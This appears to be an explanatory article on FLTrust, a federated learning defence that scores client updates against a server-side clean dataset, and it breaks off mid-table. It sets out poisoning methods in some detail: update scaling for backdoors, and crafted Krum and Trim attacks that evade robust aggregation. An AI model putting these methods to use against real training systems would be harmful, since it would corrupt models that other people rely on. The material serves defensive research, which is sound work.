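# FLTrust: scoring federated learning updates against a server's own clean data

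## Federated learning and poisoned updates

FLTrust is an aggregation rule for federated learning, which a server uses to merge what many separate devices have learned into one machine-learning model. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) designed it for cases where an attacker controls some of the devices and uses them to spoil the model, which is easy to do in federated learning. The server trains on a small set of its own clean data and compares each device's contribution with the result.

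McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) to train models on data stored on people's phones, such as typed messages and photos, without copying it to a data centre. Each device, or client, trains the model on its own examples and sends back only the resulting change to the model. Google now uses the method for next-word prediction in its Android keyboard, according to Cao and colleagues, and more than ten pharmaceutical companies have used it to search for drugs together without sharing their data with one another.

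### One round of training

We can treat a model as a vector $w$ of numbers, its parameters. Even a small classifier of handwritten digits in McMahan's experiments has 1,663,370 parameters. Training runs in rounds, and each round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current global model $w$ to all $n$ clients, or to a random sample of them.
2. Client $i$ trains that model on its own dataset $D_i$ by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, works out which way each parameter should move to reduce the error on them, moves the parameters a little that way, and repeats. It ends with a local model $w_i$.
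3. The client returns the difference $g_i = w_i - w$, its client update.
4. The server combines the client updates into one global update $g$ by means of its aggregation rule and sets $w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate that controls the size of the step.

The simplest aggregation rule is FedAvg, the one in the original Google paper. It takes the average of the client updates and weights each client by the number of examples it holds:

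$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the number of examples on client $i$ and $N$ is the total across all clients, so a client with 600 examples counts twice as much as one with 300. FedAvg remains the most widely used rule, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers.

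How similar the clients' updates are depends on how similar their data are. If the examples were distributed among clients at random, each client would hold a fair sample of the whole, and the data would be independent and identically distributed (IID). Data on phones are non-IID because each phone holds a particular person's messages and photos. To simulate non-IID data in experiments, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, split the clients into as many groups as there are classes and assign an example of class $l$ to group $l$ with probability $p$. With ten classes, $p = 0.1$ gives every group the same mix, while $p = 0.5$ puts half the examples of each class in one group.

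Non-IID data affect security as well as accuracy. Honest clients with different data send updates that point in different directions, so the server cannot assume that an unusual update is hostile. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that non-IID data make poisoning easier and weaken the rules meant to resist it.

### How one client can steer an average

A plain average gives way to a single malicious client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in one line. Suppose the server computes any weighted sum $\sum \lambda_i g_i$ with non-zero weights (in FedAvg, $\lambda_i = |D_i|/N$), and suppose the attacker, who controls client $n$, wants the result to be some vector $U$. The attacker sends

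$$g_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i g_i\Big)$$

and the sum comes out as exactly $U$, whatever the other clients sent.

A model with one parameter and five clients of equal size shows how a single attacker can control the average. Four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, so the parameter should go up by about 1. The attacker wants it to go down by 3. Five updates that average −3 must add up to −15, and the honest ones add up to 4.3, so the attacker sends −19.3. Without seeing the other updates, the attacker could not hit −3 exactly, but could still push the average down as far as it wanted by sending a large enough negative number. Setting the attacker's weight $\lambda_n$ to zero would cancel the attack, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, but the server would first have to know which client to ignore.

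### The attacker

Cao and colleagues assume an attacker who controls some of the clients but not the server. The malicious clients may be genuine devices that the attacker has taken over or fake ones that the attacker has registered. Fake clients make large attacks conceivable. Taking over half of all the phones in a system would be difficult, but fake clients "can be many", as Gong, one of FLTrust's designers, says in the talk *Secure Federated Learning*. The share of clients that the attacker controls is called the malicious fraction.

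Malicious clients may send any vector they like in each round, and they may coordinate. Researchers call this behaviour Byzantine, a term from distributed computing that also covers crashes and faulty hardware. Honest clients train correctly, and the attacker cannot interfere with their training.

Attackers vary in how much they know. At a minimum, an attacker knows the malicious clients' data and updates, the loss function, and the learning rate. In the full-knowledge setting, the attacker also knows the aggregation rule and every honest client's data and update in each round. Fang and colleagues concede that full knowledge is rarely realistic, because federated learning is meant to keep data spread across clients, but they use it to estimate the worst an attacker could do. Cao's team tests FLTrust in this setting.

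The server is honest and can inspect each client update separately, but it does not know how many clients are malicious. The assumption that it can inspect individual updates does not hold in many federated systems. These systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that gives the server only the sum of the updates, so it cannot compare them.

An untargeted attack aims to raise the model's error on all inputs until the model is useless, and is measured by the test error rate. A backdoor attack leaves ordinary performance alone but makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever the input contains a certain trigger. It is measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label. The trigger can be a small pattern of pixels or an ordinary feature of the scene. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and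 colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that classifies every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

Four attacks recur throughout the literature on FLTrust, and two of them need no knowledge of the aggregation rule.

**Label flipping** is the crudest of the attacks. On each malicious client, the attacker replaces every label $l$ with $L - l - 1$, where $L$ is the number of classes. With ten digits, a 0 becomes a 9 and a 3 becomes a 6. The client then trains normally on the false labels and sends the resulting update.

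**The Scaling attack** is a backdoor attack from Bagdasaryan's team. The attacker adds examples with a trigger and a chosen label to the malicious clients' data, trains on the mixture, and multiplies the resulting update by a factor well above 1 so that averaging does not dilute it. With ten clients holding equal amounts of data, averaging divides each update by ten, so a factor of ten cancels the dilution.

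Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that one malicious client, selected in a single round, could bring the model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 malicious participants were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while an attacker who only tampered with training data needed 400. Researchers disagree about how often anyone would attack in a single round. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls sudden replacement of a nearly finished model less realistic than a backdoor introduced over many rounds, though it adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as later training overwrites it.

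The other two, the Krum attack and the Trim attack, are aimed at particular defences, so the defences have to come first.

### Krum, median and trimmed mean

The standard defence is to replace the average with a rule that extreme values cannot shift much. FLTrust is usually compared with three such rules.

**Krum**, from Blanchard's team, discards every client update but one. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, and gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to it:

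$$s_i = \sum_{g_j \in \Gamma_{i,\,n-f-2}} \lVert g_j - g_i \rVert^2$$

where $\Gamma_{i,\,n-f-2}$ stands for that set of nearest updates. The update with the lowest score becomes the global update. In the example with five clients and $f = 1$, each score covers two neighbours. The update 1.0 has neighbours at 1.1 and 0.8 and scores 0.05, the lowest of the five, while −19.3 scores above 800. So the server moves the parameter up by 1.0.

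The score uses only the nearest neighbours because two malicious clients could defeat a score that included the distances to all the other updates. One would send an enormous update to shift the centre of all the updates, and the other would place its update at the shifted centre, where the sum of squared distances is smallest. Restricting the score to $n - f - 2$ neighbours leaves out $f + 1$ other updates. At most $f$ of these can be malicious, so at least one is honest, and every update that counts towards an honest client's score is no further away than that honest update. A remote malicious update therefore cannot inflate the scores of honest clients.

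Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, which allows at most 48 malicious clients out of 100. At most $f$ of any update's $n - f - 2$ neighbours can be malicious, so at least $n - 2f - 2$ are honest, and the condition keeps that number above zero. Even if the server chooses a malicious update, that update must therefore be close to some honest ones. The proof also assumes IID data, so that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, and it assumes that the spread of this distribution is small relative to the length of the true gradient.

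*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step of the rule, which raises its tolerance to anything below $n/2$. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues give what they describe as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

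**The coordinate-wise median** treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the $n$ values that the clients send for a parameter and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two when $n$ is even. **The trimmed mean** also treats each parameter separately, but the server discards the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and averages the rest. In the example, the median is 1.0, and the trimmed mean with $k = 1$ is about 0.97 because −19.3 and 1.4 are discarded.

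The median works only if fewer than half the clients are malicious, because only then is the middle value guaranteed to lie within the range of the honest ones. The trimmed mean has the same limit, because $k$ must be at least the number of malicious clients and less than $n/2$. The server must also choose $k$, as it must choose $f$ for Krum, and if it does not know how many clients are malicious, it has to guess.

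Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both of these rules against colluding attackers with complete knowledge of the system. They assumed that all clients' data come from one distribution. For strongly convex problems (roughly, those whose loss surface is a single bowl), they showed that no rule can push the error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{q}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nq}}$$

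where, in this formula only, $\alpha$ is the malicious fraction, and $q$ is the number of examples on each client. The trimmed mean attains that rate, and the median does too when each client holds enough data.

### Attacks built for the defence

Guarantees of this kind are weaker than they sound, because they describe how the error shrinks as data accumulate but leave out constant factors. A rule whose error is a hundred times larger satisfies the same guarantee. Fang and colleagues made this point and then exploited it by treating the attack as an optimisation problem. For a given aggregation rule, they look for the malicious updates that push the global model as far as possible against the direction it would have moved without the attack. They solve this problem again in every round, and the resulting small deviations add up.

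**The Krum attack** is the solution for Krum. One malicious client sends an update in which every parameter moves by the same amount $\lambda$, each in the wrong direction, and the other malicious clients send near-copies of it. These copies give the bad update close neighbours, which lowers its score. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$ and keeps halving it until Krum would select the update.

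With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each update by its distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. For the crafted update, 19 of those neighbours are near-identical copies sent by the other malicious clients. When the attacker had full knowledge, this attack raised the test error of a neural network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, from 0.11 to 0.77. Krum uses only one update per round, so an attacker whose update is selected determines the result of the whole round.

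**The Trim attack** targets the trimmed mean and the median. For each parameter that would have gone up, the malicious clients send values just below the smallest honest one, and for each that would have gone down, they send values just above the largest. Suppose the fifth client in the example would honestly have sent 1.2, making the median 1.1. If it sends 0.5 instead, the median drops to 1.0, as it would have with −19.3, but 0.5 does not look suspicious. The shift in one parameter in one round is small, but the attacker repeats it for every parameter in every round. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates estimates their range from the malicious clients' own data and sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean.

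In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises against the particular aggregation rule in use. An attacker can do this for any rule that can be written down, including FLTrust.

### When the honest clients are outnumbered

Fang's attacks succeed when a fifth of the clients are malicious. Fang's team excludes cases where more than half are malicious because manipulation would be easy. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all require that fewer than half of the clients be malicious, and a better formula of the same kind would not remove that limit.

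If five of ten clients send updates close to some vector $u$ and the other five send updates close to $-u$, the server cannot tell from the updates alone which five are honest and which five work for an attacker. Any rule that uses only the updates must therefore produce the same output in both cases. An output near $u$ is right if the first five are honest and badly wrong if the other five are, while an output near zero makes no progress in either case. If the attacker controls six of the ten clients, the median falls among the attacker's six updates.

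Looking for signs of forgery within the groups does not help, because the attacker can have the malicious clients follow the honest training procedure exactly, but on mislabelled examples. Their updates will then scatter and drift much as honest ones do. A record of past rounds does not help either if the malicious clients have behaved consistently from the start.

Bareilles and colleagues state the limit exactly. They measure a rule by the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the squared spread of the honest updates, in the worst case over which clients are honest. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, no rule can keep this ratio finite unless $n > 2f$, and even then it is at least $f/(n-2f)$. For 100 clients, this minimum is one third with 20 malicious, 2 with 40, and 24.5 with 49, so the best possible guarantee for any such rule is already weak well before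 the attacker controls a majority.

The solution is to use information that does not come from the clients. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) showed that when half or more of the points in a dataset may be arbitrary, a learner can still return a list of candidate answers, one of which is close to the truth, or use a small amount of verified data to identify the right answer. The learner can also combine the two, drawing up the list from the untrusted data and using the verified points to choose from it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that this can work even with far fewer verified points than the problem has dimensions, so a dataset much too small to learn from may still be large enough to select a candidate. These are theorems about statistical estimation, however, and Yin and colleagues cautioned that the early ones do not carry over directly to distributed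 training with general loss functions.

Distributed computing has a similar remedy. In *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (2025), the main machine has to compute a sub-task itself when two groups of workers report different results for it and either group could be the malicious one.

Earlier methods than FLTrust also tried to get past the majority limit in machine learning. *Zeno* (2018), a method for distributed training, is claimed to need only one non-faulty worker. By the symmetry argument, this is possible only if the server has information besides the workers' updates. Fang's team also tried giving the server a validation dataset in 2019. The server tested how each client's model affected the error or the loss on that dataset, removed the most harmful models, and passed the rest to a rule such as Krum or the trimmed mean. Filtering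 by loss stopped the Trim attack but did little against the Krum attack.

In that scheme the server used its data only to remove suspicious updates, then combined the rest with a rule that relies on an honest majority. Cao, Fang and their co-authors argue that the older rules fail because they have "no root of trust". Since every client could be malicious, no client's update can serve as the standard for the others. They therefore have the server collect a small clean dataset, train on it in every round as a client would, and use its own update as that standard.

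## The root dataset and the server's own update

Cao and colleagues call the server's small clean dataset the root dataset, $D_0$. The server computes the root update, $g_0$, from this dataset and uses it to score and rescale the clients' updates. The global update combines the rescaled client updates and does not include $g_0$.

### Computing the root update

While the clients train, the server follows the same procedure on its own data.

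1. It copies the current global model, $w^0 = w$, which is the model it has just sent to the clients.
2. It draws a random batch $B$ from $D_0$ and takes one step of stochastic gradient descent, $w^{r} = w^{r-1} - \beta\, \nabla \mathrm{Loss}(B;\, w^{r-1})$, where $\beta$ is the local learning rate.
3. It repeats step 2 until it has taken $R$ steps, the same number as each client.
4. It subtracts the model it started from: $g_0 = w^{R} - w$.

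The server uses the clients' batch size, learning rate and number of steps, so $g_0$ differs from an honest client's update only because the data differ. It has to recompute $g_0$ every round because the direction that reduces the error changes as the model changes. This takes about as much computation as one client's training and adds no work for the clients.

Suppose the global model is a straight line with two parameters, slope and intercept, both still zero. The root dataset has two examples, input 1 with correct output 3 and input 2 with correct output 5. The model predicts 0 for each input, so it falls short by 3 and by 5. If the loss is half the mean squared error, its gradient is $-(3 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot 2)/2 = -6.5$ for the slope and $-(3 + 5)/2 = -4$ for the intercept. A single step with learning rate $\beta = 0.1$ gives the root update $g_0 = (0.65,\ 0.4)$. An honest client whose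 examples lie near the same line will also send an update that raises both parameters.

### Collecting data the server can trust

The server needs labelled examples of the task that the clients are learning. Cao's team argues that a company can afford to produce them by hand because it needs only about 100. They report that Google has its employees type with its Android keyboard to create such a dataset for next-word prediction, and a company that wants to recognise digits could hire people to label some. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), whose method *Zeno++* also depends on clean data at the server, suggest that a trusted third party could supply the data, or that a group of trusted participants could upload some of their own after adding noise to protect their privacy.

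The root dataset must be clean because the server has nothing to check it against. In the example above, suppose someone had recorded the second output as −5 instead of 5. The root update would then be $(-0.35,\ -0.1)$. This one false label would reverse both signs and make the server treat honest clients as attackers. With a hundred examples instead of two, more labels would have to be wrong to have the same effect. Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned, which could happen if the company gathers it from the internet or if an insider tampers with it. They suggest that later work might divide the dataset into parts with different levels of trust.

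The root dataset does not have to be secret. In the adaptive attack that Cao's team designed, the attacker knows the direction and length of $g_0$ in every round.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) found in *XFED* that FLTrust was the only defence they tested that reliably withstood their attack. They still object to it, arguing that federated learning forbids the server to store any client data and that a root dataset breaks this principle. The objection is too broad, because a company can build a root dataset without client data, for example by having its own staff type sentences or by paying people to label digits. It is stronger where only the clients have suitable examples. A company cannot easily make up a hundred realistic hospital records, and if it asks hospitals for them, it is collecting the kind of data that federated learning was meant to leave in place.

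### Earlier defences that used server data

Cao and colleagues describe FLTrust as the first federated learning method that "bootstraps trust" to withstand malicious clients. At least three earlier defences also relied on data the server held, and one of them closely resembles FLTrust.

In *Zeno*, which Xie's team published in 2018, the server tries out each worker's contribution on a few examples. If a worker sends the gradient $u$, the server gives it the score

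$$f_r(w) - f_r(w - \gamma u) - \rho \lVert u \rVert^2$$

where $f_r$ is the average loss on the server's examples, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ sets a penalty for large gradients. A gradient scores well if applying it would reduce the loss. The server discards the $b$ gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest. In the experiments it used only four examples at a time, and it drew them after the gradients had arrived so that faulty workers could not tailor their gradients to them. When 12 of 20 workers sent reversed gradients, Zeno was the only rule in the comparison that did not diverge, while the mean, the median and Krum all did.

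Zeno has two requirements that FLTrust drops. The server must set $b$ to at least the number of faulty workers, which it does not know, and it must be able to draw examples from the same distribution as the training data. For the case where workers hold different data, Xie's team assumed that the server can access the entire training set, as it might if it had handed out the data itself, but a server in federated learning does not have that access.

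Under the rejection rules that Fang and colleagues tried in 2019, the server computes the global model with and without each client's contribution and compares the two models' error rates or losses on 100 validation examples. It then removes the $c$ clients whose inclusion increases the error rate or loss the most. The server must know $c$, an upper bound on the number of malicious clients, in advance.

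Fang's team tested both versions with a simple linear classifier on MNIST, with 20 of 100 clients malicious. Loss-based rejection combined with the trimmed mean lowered the error under the Trim attack from 0.23 to 0.12, the same as without an attack. Combined with Krum, it lowered the error under the Krum attack only from 0.72 to 0.58. When the server used the median, error-based rejection instead raised the error under the Trim attack from 0.19 to 0.25. Fang's team explains such cases by saying that rejection removed honest clients.

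The poor result against the Krum attack probably comes from testing clients one at a time. If the server leaves out the malicious update that Krum selected, Krum can select a near-copy of it, so the model hardly changes and each copy looks harmless. FLTrust avoids this problem because the server compares each update with $g_0$, whatever the other clients have sent.

Zeno++ comes closest to FLTrust. Xie's team designed it for asynchronous training, in which the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives and therefore has no batch of gradients to compare with one another. The server computes a gradient $v$ on its own validation data. When a worker's gradient arrives, the server rescales it to the length of $v$, calls the result $g$, and accepts it if

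$$\gamma \langle v, g \rangle - \rho \lVert g \rVert^2 \ge -\gamma \epsilon$$

where $\langle v, g \rangle$ is the inner product of the two vectors and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Because $g$ and $v$ have the same length, the inner product equals $\lVert v \rVert^2 \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Dividing by $\gamma \lVert v \rVert^2$ turns the test into

$$\cos\theta \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

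With the paper's settings ($\gamma = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.002$, $\epsilon = 0.1$) and a $v$ of length 1, the threshold is −0.08, so the server accepts almost any gradient within a right angle of its own and a few slightly beyond it. FLTrust also rescales each update to the length of the server's update and scores it by the angle between the two.

Zeno++ then accepts or rejects each gradient outright, while FLTrust gives each update a weight and averages all the updates of a round. Zeno++ also lets the server reuse an old $v$ for several steps to save computation. In the Zeno++ experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the server held 2,500 validation images and up to 8 of 10 workers were malicious. The model still made progress with 8 malicious workers, although the server rejected about half of the honest gradients along with the bad ones.

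Cao and colleagues' claim to be first therefore holds only if read narrowly. They cite Zeno but not Zeno++, which appeared more than a year before their paper, nor a 2018 algorithm by Xinyang Cao and Lifeng Lai that was also built for any number of malicious workers. Zeno++ already used the server's own gradient as the standard for direction and length, but Xie's team did not present it as a federated method and left that setting to future work. Fang's rejection rules were for federated learning but used an older rule for the averaging. FLTrust was new in applying the server-gradient standard to ordinary federated rounds, with graded weights and a much smaller dataset.

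### How Cao and colleagues set up their experiments

Cao's team ran FLTrust on six datasets, two of which are the same digits divided among the clients in different ways.

| Dataset | Contents | Clients (malicious) | Model | Rounds | Division of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 100 (20) | small convolutional network | 2,000 | IID, $q = 0.1$ |
| MNIST-0.5 | the same digits | 100 (20) | small convolutional network | 2,000 | non-IID, $q = 0.5$ |
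| Fashion-MNIST | pictures of clothing, 10 classes | 100 (20) | small convolutional network | 2,500 | non-IID, $q = 0.5$ |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs, 10 classes | 100 (20) | ResNet20 | 1,500 | non-IID, $q = 0.5$ |
| HAR | phone sensor readings, 6 activities | 30 (6) | logistic regression | 1,000 | one client per real user |
| CH-MNIST | tissue images from cancer patients, 8 classes | 40 (8) | ResNet20 | 2,000 | non-IID, $q = 0.5$ |

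The parameter $q$, which Fang's team called $p$, sets how unevenly the classes are spread among the clients. In MNIST-0.5, each client has roughly 600 images, and about half of them show the same digit.

In every round, every client takes one local step on a batch of 32 examples, or 64 for CIFAR-10. The server does the same, so in most of the experiments it computes each root update from about a third of its 100 examples. With one local step, an update is the negative gradient multiplied by the learning rate. The team gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious clients, an advantage they would not have in a real deployment.

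Other choices favour FLTrust. By default, the team drew the root examples at random from the clients' clean data and then removed them from the clients. The root dataset therefore had the same distribution as the overall training data, which a company relying on its employees for root data could not guarantee. Taking a single step also keeps honest updates closer together, since clients with different data drift further apart the longer they train on their own. Because all clients take part, the attacker's share is the same in every round, whereas a server that samples its clients will sometimes draw a much larger share of malicious ones.

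### How much root data, and how representative

Cao's team varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on MNIST-0.5. With 100 examples, FLTrust's error under each attack was already close to that of FedAvg without an attack, and the success rate of the Scaling attack was close to zero. More examples improved the results only slightly.

Handwritten digits are an easy task, and with ten classes the server had about ten examples of each. Mouri's team ran a harder test on Purchase-100, a dataset of customers' shopping records in 100 classes. The server again had 100 root examples, an average of one per class. In a simulation with 10,000 clients and no attack, the model reached 74.2% accuracy with FLTrust and 75.1% with plain averaging. When 20% of the clients were malicious, none of the seven attacks the team tested lowered FLTrust's accuracy by more than 6.7 percentage points.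 A root dataset can apparently be useful with very few examples per class, provided that it is a fair sample.

To test the effect of an unrepresentative root dataset, Cao's team drew a chosen fraction of it, called the bias probability, from one class and the rest evenly from the others. With ten classes, a bias probability of 0.1 gives a balanced dataset. At 0.4, a root dataset of 100 digits has 40 from one class and six or seven from each of the others. The test error under the adaptive attack rose as follows.

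| Dataset | Balanced | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MNIST-0.5 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| HAR | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

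FLTrust tolerates a bias of 0.4 on every dataset, though with some loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and fails on all of them by 0.8. The failure can be abrupt. On Fashion-MNIST, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.90 in one step of the table, and with ten classes an error of 0.90 is no better than guessing.

A strongly biased root dataset can ruin the model even when there is no attacker. On CIFAR-10, the error without any attack is 0.18 at a bias of 0.4, 0.21 at 0.6 and 0.90 at 0.8. In the extreme case where every root example comes from one class, a model that always predicts that class fits the root dataset perfectly. The root update then points towards such a model, and the server gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction.

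The adaptive attack does not always do the most damage, so the table understates the risk. On MNIST-0.1 with a bias of 0.6, the error is 0.12 under the adaptive attack but 0.89 under the Krum attack, which Fang's team designed for a different rule. The optimisation behind the adaptive attack evidently did not find a much more damaging attack that was available.

These tests also do not separate the effect of class imbalance from the effect of having too few examples. Because the root dataset stays at 100 examples, a higher bias toward one class leaves fewer examples of the others. At a bias probability of 0.8, each of the other classes has only about two. A larger dataset with the same imbalance might do better, but the experiments do not test this. They also vary only the class proportions, and all the images still come from the same pool as the clients' data. Employees who type test sentences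 may differ from the public in vocabulary, age or language, and the bias probability does not measure those differences.

The meaning of the bias probability also depends on the number of classes. Mouri and colleagues say they set the bias to 0.1 so that each class contributes equally to the root dataset. That is correct for ten classes, but in Purchase-100 an equal share is 0.01, so a bias probability of 0.1, as Cao defines it, would give one class ten times its equal share. Their description does not make clear whether the root dataset they used for Purchase-100 was balanced or biased in this way.

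### Why the server does not simply train on its own data

A server with clean data could ignore the clients and train on that data alone. Cao's team tested this as FLTrust-Server, which malicious clients can't poison because it uses no client updates. Its error on MNIST-0.5 was 0.21, compared with 0.05 for FLTrust without an attack and at most 0.06 under the attacks. The server's hundred digits are too few to train an accurate model, but they are enough to estimate roughly which way the model should move.

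Xie's team had made the same comparison for Zeno++, because a reader might suspect that the method amounted to training on the validation data. Even with 2,500 images, a server training alone did badly on CIFAR-10, while Zeno++ did much better with 8 of its 10 workers malicious. The comparison is a useful check on any method of this kind, because if an attack pushes the error above what the server could achieve alone, the server would do better without the clients.

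A milder alternative, which Cao's team calls FLTrust-withServer, keeps the clients and also includes the root update in the average, with the highest possible trust score of 1. On MNIST-0.5 its error was 0.07 without an attack and between 0.08 and 0.10 under label flipping and the Krum, Trim and Scaling attacks, slightly worse than FLTrust each time. Under the adaptive attack its error was 0.94, compared with 0.06 for FLTrust.

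Cao and colleagues explain that the root dataset is small and may not resemble the clients' data, so giving its update full weight reduces the honest clients' contribution. This explains the rise from 0.05 to 0.07 well enough, but it is harder to see how it could explain 0.94. If 80 honest clients had trust scores averaging 0.2, for example, their scores would total 16, and the root update would make up at most one seventeenth of the average. The root update would also be clean and point in roughly the right direction. The 0.94 result is a reason to leave the root update out of the average, but its cause remains unexplained.

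## The trust score

The server scores each client by comparing the direction of its update with that of the root update. Cao and colleagues define the trust score of client $i$ as

$$TS_i = \max(0,\ c_i), \qquad c_i = \frac{\langle g_i, g_0 \rangle}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_0 \rVert}$$

The server computes the inner product $\langle g_i, g_0 \rangle$ by multiplying the two updates parameter by parameter and adding up the products. It then divides by the two lengths to get the cosine similarity $c_i$, the cosine of the angle between the updates. $c_i$ is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A client that multiplies its update by a thousand gets the same score, because the length cancels out.

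In the straight-line example, the root update was $(0.65,\ 0.4)$ for slope and intercept. A client update of $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ has a cosine of 0.97 with the root update. An update of $(0.6,\ -0.3)$ changes the slope in the same direction as the root update but the intercept in the opposite direction, and has a cosine of 0.53. An update of $(-0.5,\ -0.2)$ has a cosine of −0.99, so its trust score is zero.

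A model with two parameters is a poor guide to what counts as a high score, because two random directions in a plane have a cosine above 0.5 a third of the time. The small network that Cao's team trained on digits has more than 100,000 parameters. With that many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and their cosine is typically about 0.003, positive or negative. A score of 0.3 is therefore high, around a hundred times what chance would typically produce.

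### What the cut-off at zero removes

The cut-off removes every client update that has a negative cosine with the root update, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. When the server takes a single training step, as it does in Cao's experiments, the root update points in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on the server's batch. The cut-off then discards client updates that would raise that loss and keeps those that would lower it, at least for small steps. Zeno's score makes a similar check, but FLTrust's needs only one inner product per client.

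Cao's team measured how much the cut-off matters by removing it. They call this version FLTrust-NoReLU, after ReLU, the usual machine-learning name for $\max(0, x)$. The test errors on MNIST-0.5, with 20 of 100 clients malicious in the attacks, were as follows.

| | No attack | Label flipping | Krum attack | Trim attack | Scaling attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cut-off | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
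| Full rule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Without the cut-off, every attack reduces the model's accuracy to the level of guessing or below. This includes simple label flipping, which barely affects a plain average on this dataset. Cao and colleagues explain that an update with a negative cosine still harms the global update, but they do not say why the effect is so large.

The cut-off is probably there because of the division that follows. The server multiplies each update by its score, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the scores. A negative score does little harm by itself, since it reverses an update that opposed the root update, making it point partly in the root direction. But negative scores also shrink the sum. Suppose 80 honest clients have a cosine of 0.3 and 20 malicious ones send the exact opposite of the root update. Without the cut-off, the scores add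 up to $24 - 20 = 4$, and the model moves 6.8 times the length of the root update in the root direction, instead of 0.3 times with the cut-off. If the honest clients have a cosine of only 0.2, the sum is $16 - 20 = -4$, and the whole global update reverses.

The version with no cut-off had an error of 0.28 even when there was no attack. If every honest update had a positive cosine, the cut-off would have changed nothing and the two versions would have trained the same model. Some honest clients must therefore have sent updates that pointed away from the root update, and the full rule must have discarded them. This did little damage on MNIST-0.5, where FLTrust's error without an attack was only slightly higher than FedAvg's 0.04. Cao's team compared the two versions only on this dataset.

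### Why honest clients score far below 1

An honest client's update can differ from the root update even when both come from the same kind of data, because each depends on a small random batch. We can estimate the size of this difference, but the estimate is our own and not a published result.

Let $G$ be the squared length of the true gradient, which a client would get by averaging over all possible examples. The gradient from a batch of $n$ examples is the true gradient plus an error, and the variance of this error is the variance for a single example divided by $n$ (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*). If $V$ is the variance for a single example, summed over all parameters, the batch gradient has an expected squared length of $G + V/n$. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to measure noise in training runs.

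The errors of two independent batches have nothing in common. In high dimension, they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true gradient, so they lengthen both vectors but add almost nothing to the inner product, which stays near $G$. For a client batch of $n_1$ examples and a root batch of $n_2$, this gives

$$c \approx \frac{G}{\sqrt{(G + V/n_1)(G + V/n_2)}}$$

If $G = 1$ and $V = 64$, batches of 32 examples, the size in most of Cao's experiments, give a cosine of $1/(1+2) = 0.33$. If the server used all 100 root examples in its step, the cosine would rise to 0.45. Even with unlimited root data it would reach only 0.58, because the client's batch would still be noisy.

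The value of 64 is realistic for early training. McCandlish's team call the ratio $V/G$ the gradient noise scale and show that it roughly predicts the batch size beyond which larger batches help little. For a simple model that classifies house numbers in photographs, they found this point near 64 in the first phase of training.

The ratio grows later in training because the true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum of the loss, while the gradients of individual examples vary about as much as before. If $V$ stays at 64, the estimate falls as follows.

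| $G$ | $V/G$ | Both batches 32 | Client 32, root 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
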